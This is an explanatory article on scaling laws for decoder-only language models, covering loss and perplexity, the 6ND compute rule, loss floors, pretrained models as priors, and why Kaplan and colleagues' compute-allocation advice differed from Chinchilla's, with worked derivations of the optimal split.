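# Scaling Laws for Decoder-Only Language Models and Their Use as General Learners

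## What a scaling law predicts, and what it means to reuse a model as a prior

A scaling law for language models is a fitted formula that estimates how well a model will predict text, given the model's size, the amount of text it is trained on, and the computation used in training. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their errors, and use the curve to predict the error of a larger model before training it. "Law" here means a regularity in measurements, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges that the reason for this regularity is still unclear.

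Predictable learning curves were known before large language models. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on increasingly large subsets of data for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four domains the error fell along the same kind of curve, and better architectures lowered the curve without making it steeper.

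A forecast of this kind lets a developer choose the size of a large training run before paying for it. Developers also reuse one trained model as the starting point for many kinds of work, including work that its training text barely covered. Depending on what the error curve measures, its smooth fall may not mean that each larger model will be a better starting point for all of this work.

### Next-token prediction

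A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text the model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the first systematic study of scaling laws for language, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Most current systems, including GPT, Claude and Llama, compute these probabilities with a decoder-only transformer. A transformer is a stack of layers in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions through an operation called attention. "Decoder-only" means that a position can gather information only from itself and earlier positions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the network enforces this with a mask, which adds zero to the attention scores of permitted positions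 and minus infinity to those of later ones. Later tokens therefore get a weight of exactly zero when the network turns the scores into weights.

The mask makes training efficient. If the text "The cat sat down" is split into four tokens, the first position has to predict "cat" from "The", the second "sat" from "The cat", and the third "down" from "The cat sat". The whole text is available during training, so the network makes all three predictions in a single pass. Each position reads the true preceding tokens, even where the model would have guessed something else, which is usually called teacher forcing (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026). Without the mask, the first position could copy "cat" from the next position instead of learning to predict it. Kaplan and colleagues trained on stretches of 1,024 tokens, so each stretch gave about a thousand graded predictions per pass. When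 generating new text, the model has to produce tokens one at a time, because it needs its own last token before it can produce the next.

### Loss, perplexity and bits

Suppose the model gave the three correct tokens these probabilities:

| Correct next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm | Negative logarithm to base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1/8 | 2.079 | 3 |
| sat | 1/4 | 1.386 | 2 |
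| down | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.386 | 2 |

The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Here it is 1.386, in units called nats. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, in this case 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Dividing the loss by the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) converts it to bits, here 2 bits per token. A compression program that used the model's probabilities could therefore store these three words in about six bits. For this reason, Pachocki (2026) treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

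Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models on a fixed set of its own code. A base model has completed pretraining, the long initial training on general data, but has had no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The differences look small. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to perplexities of 2.69 and 2.48.

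Such comparisons require the same text, split into the same tokens. A tokenizer that splits text into shorter pieces makes each piece easier to predict, which lowers the loss per token even if the model is no better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the OpenAI series may not correct for this, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

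### Parameters, tokens and compute

Scaling laws use three variables. N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications).

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes approximately C = 6ND operations. Nearly all of them come from multiplying by large matrices of parameters. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one number per token, and the result is added to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change to lower the loss, takes about 4N per token because it does two rounds of multiplication of the same size, one to find each parameter's effect on the loss and one to carry the error signal down to the layer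 below. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

The rule leaves out the compute used to compare positions with one another in attention. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the ratio of this compute to the 2N term is the length of the text in tokens divided by 12 times the width of the network (how many numbers it carries per token). For 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, that is about 5 percent, and they ignore it. At 100,000 tokens, the same network would use about five times as much compute on these comparisons as on its parameters. D in the rule must also count tokens processed, so text that a run reads twice counts twice.

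### Power laws and the loss floor

A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. For models with ample training data, Kaplan and colleagues found

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.076, which is 0.95, whether the model had a million parameters before or a billion. The exponent for data was 0.095, and for compute spent in the best way 0.050. These are slow returns. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million times as much.

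The table shows this law's predictions for a range of model sizes. It also shows predictions from an invented law with a floor of 1.5, built to agree with the first at one million and one billion parameters.

| Parameters (N) | Loss, pure power law | Its logarithm (base 10) | Loss, with floor of 1.5 | Its logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 4.02 | 0.604 | 4.02 | 0.604 |
| 10⁷ | 3.37 | 0.528 | 3.27 | 0.515 |
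| 10⁸ | 2.83 | 0.452 | 2.75 | 0.439 |
| 10⁹ | 2.38 | 0.376 | 2.38 | 0.376 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.99 | 0.300 | 2.12 | 0.326 |
| 10¹¹ | 1.67 | 0.224 | 1.93 | 0.286 |
| 10¹² | 1.41 | 0.148 | 1.81 | 0.256 |

On logarithmic axes, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance, the pure power law is a straight line, and its logarithm drops by 0.076 at every row. On ordinary axes the same numbers drop steeply and then flatten, which can make it look as if increasing N no longer helps. The law with a floor flattens even on logarithmic axes, where its logarithm drops by 0.089 at first and by only 0.030 at the end.

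The loss must have a floor above zero, because text is not fully predictable. Several continuations of "The cat sat" are plausible, and no amount of training can reveal which one a writer chose. The fitted value of this floor is the irreducible loss, and the rest of the loss is reducible. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that their curves must flatten before reaching zero, but saw no flattening in their data. The table suggests that this is weak evidence against a floor, because the two laws differ by at most about 3 percent between one million and one billion parameters. At a trillion parameters, the floor makes the loss more than a quarter higher. Later formulas usually include a floor as a fitted constant. Nobody knows where the floor lies for OpenAI's code, as Pachocki concedes in 杨's account.

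A scaling law is also different from a trend over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This shows that something changed at OpenAI, but not whether the company used more compute or used it better. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which is the plot a scaling law would require.

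### A pretrained model as a prior

A prior is what a learner assumes before it sees data from the problem at hand. Suppose a coin comes up heads three times in three tosses. A learner that uses only those tosses will estimate a 100 percent chance of heads. A learner with long experience of coins might start as if it had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, so it would estimate 53/103, or about 51 percent.

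If the coin is an ordinary one, the experienced learner is nearly right from the start. The inexperienced learner has to learn from the tosses, and Hestness and colleagues derive its learning curve. After n tosses of a fair coin, its average error is about 1/√(2πn), a power law with exponent −0.5. The error is still 4 percentage points after 100 tosses, and halving it takes four times as many tosses. For word-level language models, the loss falls much more slowly with data. They measured an exponent of about −0.066, which means that halving the loss takes some 36,000 times as much data. A prior that lets a learner skip the early part of such a curve is therefore very valuable.

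A prior can also do harm. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, and 100 tosses give 90 heads. The inexperienced learner estimates 90 percent, while the experienced one estimates (50 + 90)/200, or 70 percent.

Pretraining puts a language model in roughly the position of the experienced learner. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, list sentences that are easier to complete with some piece of knowledge, such as that dahlias are flowers or that the square root of 4 is 2. Another of their examples could teach a model to associate professors with men. The parameters contain all of this before the model is given a new task, whether or not it helps with that task. Data from the new task can then be used for fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes its parameters, or for in-context learning, in which the model improves from examples placed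 in the input and its parameters stay the same.

The comparison with the coin is loose. The coin learner's prior consists of two numbers, while a network's prior is implicit in the probabilities it produces, and nobody can write it down. Researchers also disagree about whether in-context learning resembles the exact updating in the coin example. Jurafsky and Martin report that examples with wrong answers can still improve a model's results. Apparently the examples mainly show the task and the format, and the answers come largely from pretraining.

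The prior's contents depend on the training data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes pretrained models as approximators of their data distribution, the mix of texts they were trained on. A general learner, meaning a system that needs little data to learn tasks from many domains, would need a prior informative enough to reduce the data needed, but weak enough for new data to override it when a domain is unusual.

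### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who talk about scaling may mean that loss falls predictably, that performance on tasks rises predictably, or that larger pretrained models learn unfamiliar domains from less data. The evidence for predictable loss is strong. Some of the trends Kaplan and colleagues found span more than seven orders of magnitude. But predictable loss does not by itself establish either of the other claims.

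Loss is an average over all tokens, but success at a task may depend on only a few of them. Suppose five tokens in a 1,000-token solution are decisive. If the model's probability for each of the five rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the chance of getting all five right rises from 1 in 100,000 to 59 percent, while the loss on the whole text falls by only 0.011. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount without improving the model's performance on the task.

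The OpenAI figures raised the same difficulty. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Models with the same loss can also differ in ability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models with downloadable parameters, using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. At a fixed base-model perplexity, scores rose about 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of such models (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). Much of that gain presumably came from post-training, which a pretraining scaling law does not cover.

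The curves measure even less directly whether a model can learn an unfamiliar domain from less data. Two findings by Kaplan and colleagues come close to testing this. Larger models reached a given loss after fewer training tokens, but only on the same kind of text throughout. When the team tested its models on books, Wikipedia and other web text, the loss stayed a roughly constant distance from the loss on the training distribution as both fell. This is encouraging for transfer, but the models were not trained further on the new text, and all of it was ordinary writing.

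The coin example shows how the inference could fail. A learner that has seen half a million heads and half a million tails from ordinary coins predicts ordinary coins well, but after 90 heads in 100 tosses of the bent coin, it still estimates a 50 percent chance of heads. If it had instead seen many differently bent coins, it would have learned how much coins vary and adjusted within a few dozen tosses. Large text collections are varied, so a language model may well be closer to this second case, but a loss curve measured on more of the same text cannot show whether it is. The direct test is to give a pretrained model and an untrained one the same data from the new domain, and to measure how much more data the untrained one needs to match the pretrained one.

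## Design the small training runs and count their size correctly

The evidence that loss falls predictably comes from sets of small training runs, and a flaw in those runs carries over into the forecast. Kaplan and colleagues described their runs in detail. Later researchers overturned the study's main advice, on how to divide compute between parameters and data, and then worked out why it was wrong. The study is therefore a useful example of how to plan such runs and how they can mislead.

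### The runs behind the first laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. It holds about 23 billion tokens, of which they kept 0.66 billion for testing. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those in the embedding. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps. At each step, the model processed a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about half a million tokens, and the optimizer used the model's errors to adjust the parameters once. A full run therefore processed 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the collection.

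To measure a law in one variable, researchers have to make sure that the other two are not limiting the model's performance. For the law in N, the team trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until they had nearly stopped improving. For the law in D, they trained a single model on subsets of different sizes and stopped each run when the test loss no longer fell. For the law in C, they took the lowest loss any model reached at each compute budget. The resulting exponents were 0.076 for N, 0.095 for D and 0.050 for C. The exponent for C includes a correction for batch size. Nearly all the runs used the same batch size, which wastes compute at some stages of training, so the team estimated how much compute a much smaller batch would have needed. Without this correction the exponent was 0.057.

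The small runs should span several factors of ten in compute, because a narrower range gives a poor estimate of the exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute lowers a loss of 3 nats by about 0.33, while doubling the compute lowers it by only about 0.10. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that repeating a run with different random starting values changes the loss by about 0.02, which is a fifth of the drop from doubling.

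"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also found that a model's shape matters little if N stays fixed. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, so one family of similarly proportioned models is enough. It is still worth keeping the proportions steady from one size to the next, because with an exponent of 0.05, making up a 3 percent difference in loss takes about 1.8 times the compute.

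### Advice that did not last

From these runs, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C to the power 0.73, and the number of training tokens only as C to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found instead that both should grow equally, with exponents of about 0.5, so each would be about 3.2 times larger with ten times the compute.

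The difference becomes very large over a long extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues spent about 5.9 × 10²³ operations training Chinchilla, the model they built to test their rule. For that budget, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a model of roughly 800 billion parameters trained on some 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, and outperformed much larger models.

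The earlier advice looks inconsistent even with the exponents in the same paper. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the loss falls faster with data than with parameters, which would seem to favour data. But the two results measure data differently. In the law for D, the models could reread a limited text many times, so D is the amount of distinct text. The allocation advice came from how loss fell during training. In the formula fitted to those curves, the part of the loss due to short training shrinks with an exponent of 0.76, ten times the exponent for model size. Long training therefore adds little, and the formula implies that training should stop while the loss is still about 10 percent above the level the model would eventually reach.

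Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that if data grew as slowly as they advised, the law for C would eventually predict a lower loss than the law for D allowed. The two curves crossed at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of about ten. They conjectured that models at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text. A simpler reading now is that the data growth they advised was too slow. If tokens grow as C to the power 0.5, the law for D predicts that loss falls as C to the power −0.0475, which almost matches the −0.050 of the law for C, and most of the contradiction disappears.

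The best model size is also hard to measure, because the compute needed to reach a given loss changes little around it. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. This gives developers leeway in choosing a size, but it also means that a small bias in the measured loss or compute can shift the estimated best size a long way.

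### Parameters left out of the count

A language model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. The table of these vectors is called the embedding, and its size is the vocabulary size multiplied by the network's width. Looking up a vector takes almost no computation, but the last layer uses a full matrix multiplication to compare the network's result with a vector for every token and produce the probabilities. Some models use the same table for both steps.

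Kaplan and colleagues sensibly left the embedding out of N because, without it, the losses of models with different depths fell on a single line. But they also left the last layer's operations out of C. This hardly matters for a large model. With 48 layers and a width of 1,600, their formula for N (12 × layers × width²) gives 1.47 billion parameters, and the embedding table would add only 80 million. But with 2 layers and a width of 128, the formula gives 0.39 million and the table would add 6.4 million, so the compute for the small model is too low by a factor of about 17.

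Leaving out the embeddings raises the exponent of the fitted law. Suppose the best number of tokens grows in proportion to a model's total size. From the small model to the large one, total size and the number of tokens each grow 228-fold. The parameter count without embeddings grows 3,750-fold, so the compute based on that count grows 3,750 × 228, or about 850,000-fold. A power law relating model size to compute through these two points then has an exponent of 0.60, instead of the 0.50 obtained by counting all parameters.

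The bias is worse among even smaller models, where nearly all the parameters are in the table. The table grows in proportion to width, but the rest of the network grows with the cube of the width if depth increases in proportion. Doubling the width then doubles the total size and the number of tokens, but multiplies the counted size by 8 and the counted compute by 16. Since 8 = 16^0.75, the fitted exponent would be 0.75, close to the published 0.73.

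Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, rewrote the Chinchilla study's loss formula in terms of parameters without embeddings and simulated 20 training curves over Kaplan and colleagues' range of model sizes. The best model size grew with compute with an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted the embeddings and 0.74 when they left them out. The models covered less than a sixfold range of size, which is very narrow for fitting an exponent, but the comparison is clean because only the counting changed.

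If every parameter count is wrong by the same factor, the line on logarithmic axes moves sideways but keeps its slope. Leaving out the embedding table changes the slope, because the table makes up most of a small model and little of a large one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) similarly finds that the Chinchilla results hold despite sizable errors in the parameter counts but are more sensitive to additive or systematic errors.

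### Warm-up, batch size and the learning rate

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment at roughly Kaplan and colleagues' scale, training 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. They began with settings close to the original ones and corrected them one after another. The table gives the exponent for the best model size on each of their two text collections.

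| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original settings | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer counted in N and C | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned by model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first row is well above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' uncorrected exponent was 0.88. The 0.73 already includes their adjustment for batch size.

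The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters. Training usually starts with a warm-up, in which the rate rises gradually from near zero, because large early steps can make training unstable. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. That is brief for a run of 131 billion tokens, but at small budgets the best run was about as long as the warm-up or even shorter. Small models had to keep training to get past the warm-up, which inflated the best number of tokens at small budgets. As a result, that number seemed to grow slowly as budgets rose, and most of the increase in budget seemed best used for larger models. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

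Batch size caused a similar problem. With half a million tokens per batch, the best runs for the smallest models lasted only a few hundred steps, probably too few for the optimizer to work well. Porian and colleagues searched for good batch sizes and learning rates on models of up to 108 million parameters, then fitted power laws to choose the settings for larger ones. They also had to change β₂, the setting that controls how long the optimizer averages over past gradients, because the usual value worked badly with small batches.

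A smooth curve of loss against compute is poor evidence that the runs behind it were sound. Kaplan and colleagues' curve showed no sign of the errors in their runs. In the reproduction, the long warm-up and the untuned settings each raised the loss of the smallest runs by up to 0.5 nats, while leaving the last layer out of the count made the compute for those runs look smaller than it was. These errors almost cancelled, so the flawed curve lay nearly on top of the corrected one, even though the recommended model sizes were quite different.

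### The learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, the learning rate schedule. After the warm-up, most training runs lower the learning rate along a cosine curve that reaches its minimum at a planned end point. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) recount the Chinchilla project's finding that this schedule gives its best loss only when its length matches the run, and that losses measured partway through make the model look worse than it could be. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every budget. Porian and colleagues estimate that the best of those runs ended before the learning rate had fallen by even 1.5 percent.

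The observation was correct, but it explains little of the disagreement. Porian and colleagues lowered their exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57 by matching the decay to each run's length, and they later obtained 0.50 with no decay. When Pearce and Song compared schedules on their tiny models, a constant learning rate chosen separately for each size gave 0.49, the same as six runs per size with matched cosine schedules. Using one rate for all sizes gave 0.58, so tuning the rate for each size mattered more than decaying it. Hoffmann and colleagues were right to suspect the schedule, but the problem was the warm-up at its start rather than the decay at its end.

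Learning-rate decay still matters for forecasting the loss itself. Porian and colleagues found that it lowered the loss substantially, and by more as compute grew. *Straight to Zero* (2025) compared schedules on models of 111 million to 1.7 billion parameters and found that linear decay to zero worked best for runs of about 20 tokens per parameter. Small runs with a constant rate can therefore show how to divide a compute budget, but forecasts based on them will overestimate the loss of a large run that uses decay.

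Constant-rate runs need less compute because one run can supply a result for every budget it passes through, whereas a cosine schedule requires a new run for each. Porian and colleagues used 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations on a set of runs with a fixed schedule and 3.0 × 10²⁰ on the set with matched decay. Even the larger figure is about 0.05 percent of Chinchilla's training compute. A common compromise, which Hägele and colleagues studied, is to train at a constant rate and branch off short decay phases at the budgets of interest.

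### How much each cause explains

On RefinedWeb, Porian and colleagues' corrections lowered the exponent by 0.34 in total. Counting the last layer accounted for 38 percent of the drop, shortening the warm-up for 31 percent, matching the decay for 9 percent, and tuning the optimizer for 22 percent. These shares are only a rough guide because they depend on the order of the corrections, and the optimizer step also removed the decay.

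Batch size has little effect on the published exponent of 0.73. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the old size count and warm-up, they got 0.72. By their account, the count and the warm-up together produce the published figure. Pearce and Song reach it with the count alone, which leaves none of it to attribute to the warm-up.

The range of sizes may account for much of this difference. Pearce and Song's simulation includes models with as few as 790 non-embedding parameters, where the miscount is worst, while Porian and colleagues' smallest model has 5 million. But Pearce and Song also assume that the Chinchilla formula holds for models far smaller than any that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. The exact split will be hard to settle because Kaplan and colleagues' raw data are not public. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) has to use Porian and colleagues' runs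 as a stand-in.

More recent evidence supports the counting explanation. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, a study mainly about scaling on artificial data, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) also trained two-layer transformers on 100-token sequences of ordinary web text. When they counted embeddings, the optimal model size and number of training tokens grew at nearly the same rate as compute increased. When they left embeddings out, the exponents were 0.74 for size and 0.39 for tokens. These should add up to about 1 under the usual approximation, so the second fit is rough. Still, leaving out embeddings produced this gap without any change to the learning-rate schedule. Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge that the schedule and other factors may matter more in deeper models.

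The exponent for size fell from 0.5 to about 0.42 when the same team used different rules for scaling initial parameters and learning rates with width. They call this result preliminary, and the models had only two or four layers. Still, it suggests that the best way to divide a compute budget depends on the training recipe, and that the small runs should use the recipe planned for the large one.

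### Fits without a floor

The two studies also differed on how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues' uncorrected exponent was 0.057, while the Chinchilla formula implies 0.155 to 0.178. Most of this difference arises because Kaplan's exponent describes the whole loss, while the Chinchilla range describes only the reducible part above the loss floor.

If the floor is 1.8 nats and a model has a loss of 3.3, then 1.5 of that loss is reducible. With an exponent of 0.178, ten times the compute cuts the reducible part by a third, to about 1.0, and the total to 2.8. Fitting a power law with no floor to these two totals would give an exponent of 0.072. Over the next tenfold increase, the same method would give 0.055. Progress would seem to be slowing, although the reducible loss still falls by a third with each tenfold increase in compute.

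Pearce and Song confirmed this by simulation. They generated losses from the Chinchilla formula, left out the embeddings and fitted a curve without a floor. The resulting exponent was 0.066 to 0.069, not far from Kaplan and colleagues' result. Barkeshli and colleagues tested the effect on six models from Pythia, a public family of language models. Dropping the floor roughly halved the exponent for model size and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times as large. They warn that the true curve should bend on logarithmic axes, so a straight line there does not show that the fit is good.

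### Checks for someone else's runs

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) is an example of adequate reporting. Its models range from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and it gives most sizes both with and without embeddings. The difference is large for small models, and one with 186 million parameters in total has only 96 million without embeddings. The study also includes the last layer in its compute, sets the warm-up at 2 percent of each run, and fits a rule for the learning rate at each size. In contrast, *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most leave out details needed to reproduce their results.

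For a new set of runs, these are the things to look for:

- **Parameter count.** N and C should both include the last layer. If many of the models have fewer than about 200 million parameters, ask for the exponent under both ways of counting.
- **Warm-up.** Compare it with the shortest runs in the fit. After Porian and colleagues' correction, the best run at every budget was at least five times as long as its warm-up.
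- **Tuning.** The learning rate and batch size should suit each model size. If all sizes share one setting, the smallest models have probably done worse than they could.
- **Schedule.** A forecast of the loss needs small runs that lower the learning rate in the same way as the planned large run. Losses read off in the middle of a cosine schedule are too high.
- **Range of sizes.** At each budget, the researchers should have trained models both smaller and larger than the one they call best. Because the curve is so flat near its lowest point, they should also give an uncertainty for the best size.
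- **Floor.** An exponent from a fit without a floor describes only the range that the runs covered, and nobody should compare it with one from a fit that has a floor.

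## Fit the loss formula and divide a compute budget

A developer can fit a formula to the losses from reliable small runs and use it to choose the large model's size and training length. Most studies still start from the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, DeepMind's Chinchilla study. The study used more than 400 runs, with models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion training tokens.

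### Three sources of loss

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L, N and D have the same meaning as before, and the other five symbols are constants that the fit has to find.

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the loss due to limited size, because a network with N parameters cannot match the ideal predictor even after perfect training. B/D^β is the loss due to limited training, because the network sees only a sample of text and takes a finite number of steps.

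Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, these constants give a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53 nats. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.076, and doubling the tokens would lower it by 0.080. With unlimited text, the loss would still be 2.17, because only adding parameters can reduce the 0.357 term.

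The formula adds the two terms, so doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. This assumption keeps the mathematics simple, but it may well be false.

### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute in three ways.

They began with training curves. They trained four models at each of a range of sizes, with the longest run at each size 16 times as long as the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss, then fitted power laws to the model sizes and token counts of those runs.

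For the equal-compute profiles, also called IsoFLOP profiles, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that every run used the same compute. Plotting loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve for each budget. They fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and fitted a power law relating the nine best sizes to compute.

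The parametric method fits the loss formula to the final losses of all these runs and calculates the best split from the fitted constants. It is the only one of the three methods that also predicts the loss for any N and D.

| Method | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Tokens for a model with 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 21.2 trillion |
| Equal-compute profiles | 0.49 | 0.51 | 26.5 trillion |
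| Parametric fit | 0.46 | 0.54 | 94.1 trillion |

The three exponents look similar, and all are far from Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73 for size, a value that came largely from flaws in the small runs. Equal-compute profiles on two other datasets gave 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code. But small differences in the exponent matter after a long extrapolation, so in the last column the parametric fit gives more than four times as many tokens as the training curves do.

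### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, the three methods estimated a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end of this range for Chinchilla, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of varied text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 percent correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. The two models also differed in optimizer, tokenizer and mix of training text, which may also have affected the results. Because Chinchilla was trained on more text, its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages, so the team gave more weight to tests such as MMLU than to the loss.

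The result is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its training data, but it does little to show that 70 billion parameters was the right size. DeepMind trained no 40-billion-parameter model for comparison, and even that might not have distinguished the two sizes. The refitted formula predicts that the best model at this budget would beat a 40-billion-parameter one by only 0.003 nats, far less than the roughly 0.02 nats by which repeats of the same run differ.

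### Deriving the best split

The parametric method needs the values of N and D that minimize L for a given compute budget C. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D at C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula gives

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger N lowers the size term but leaves fewer tokens, which raises the data term. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

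−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in leads to a simple condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more tokens. If the two sides were unequal, the developer could lower the loss by moving compute from one to the other. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

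with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5, and parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. If β is smaller, the data term shrinks more slowly, so tokens should grow faster than parameters. E does not appear in the optimal allocation, so two fits with different values of E can still give the same model size, although in practice a change in E usually shifts the other constants too.

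### The same budget with different constants

Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's training compute at 5.76 × 10²³ operations, so C/6 is 9.6 × 10²². Their paper gives the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Then αA = 138.2 and βB = 115.0. Their ratio is 1.2016, and raising it to the power 1/0.62 gives G = 1.345. The exponent for N is 0.28/0.62 = 0.4516, and 9.6 × 10²² to that power is 2.39 × 10¹⁰. Multiplying this by G gives about 32 billion parameters for the best model, which trains on 3.0 trillion tokens.

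This is less than half the size of Chinchilla, the model the study presents as compute-optimal. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, investigated the mismatch. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a plot in the paper, using each point's position and its colour, which showed the loss. They excluded five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

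With their constants, αA = 167.6 and βB = 762.9. Their ratio is 0.2198, so G = 0.2198^(1/0.7136) = 0.1196. The exponent for N is 0.5126, and (9.6 × 10²²)^0.5126 = 6.04 × 10¹¹. Multiplying this by G gives about 72 billion parameters, and dividing 9.6 × 10²² by that count gives about 1.3 trillion tokens. Both are very close to Chinchilla's values.

| Constants | Best N | Best D | Tokens per parameter |
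|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, as printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Original fit, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
| Chinchilla as built | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The source files of the original paper contain the unrounded constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. These reproduce the 40 billion parameters that the paper reports for the parametric method. Rounding therefore accounts for the drop from 40 to 32 billion, while the larger drop from 72 to 40 billion comes from a fault in the fitting.

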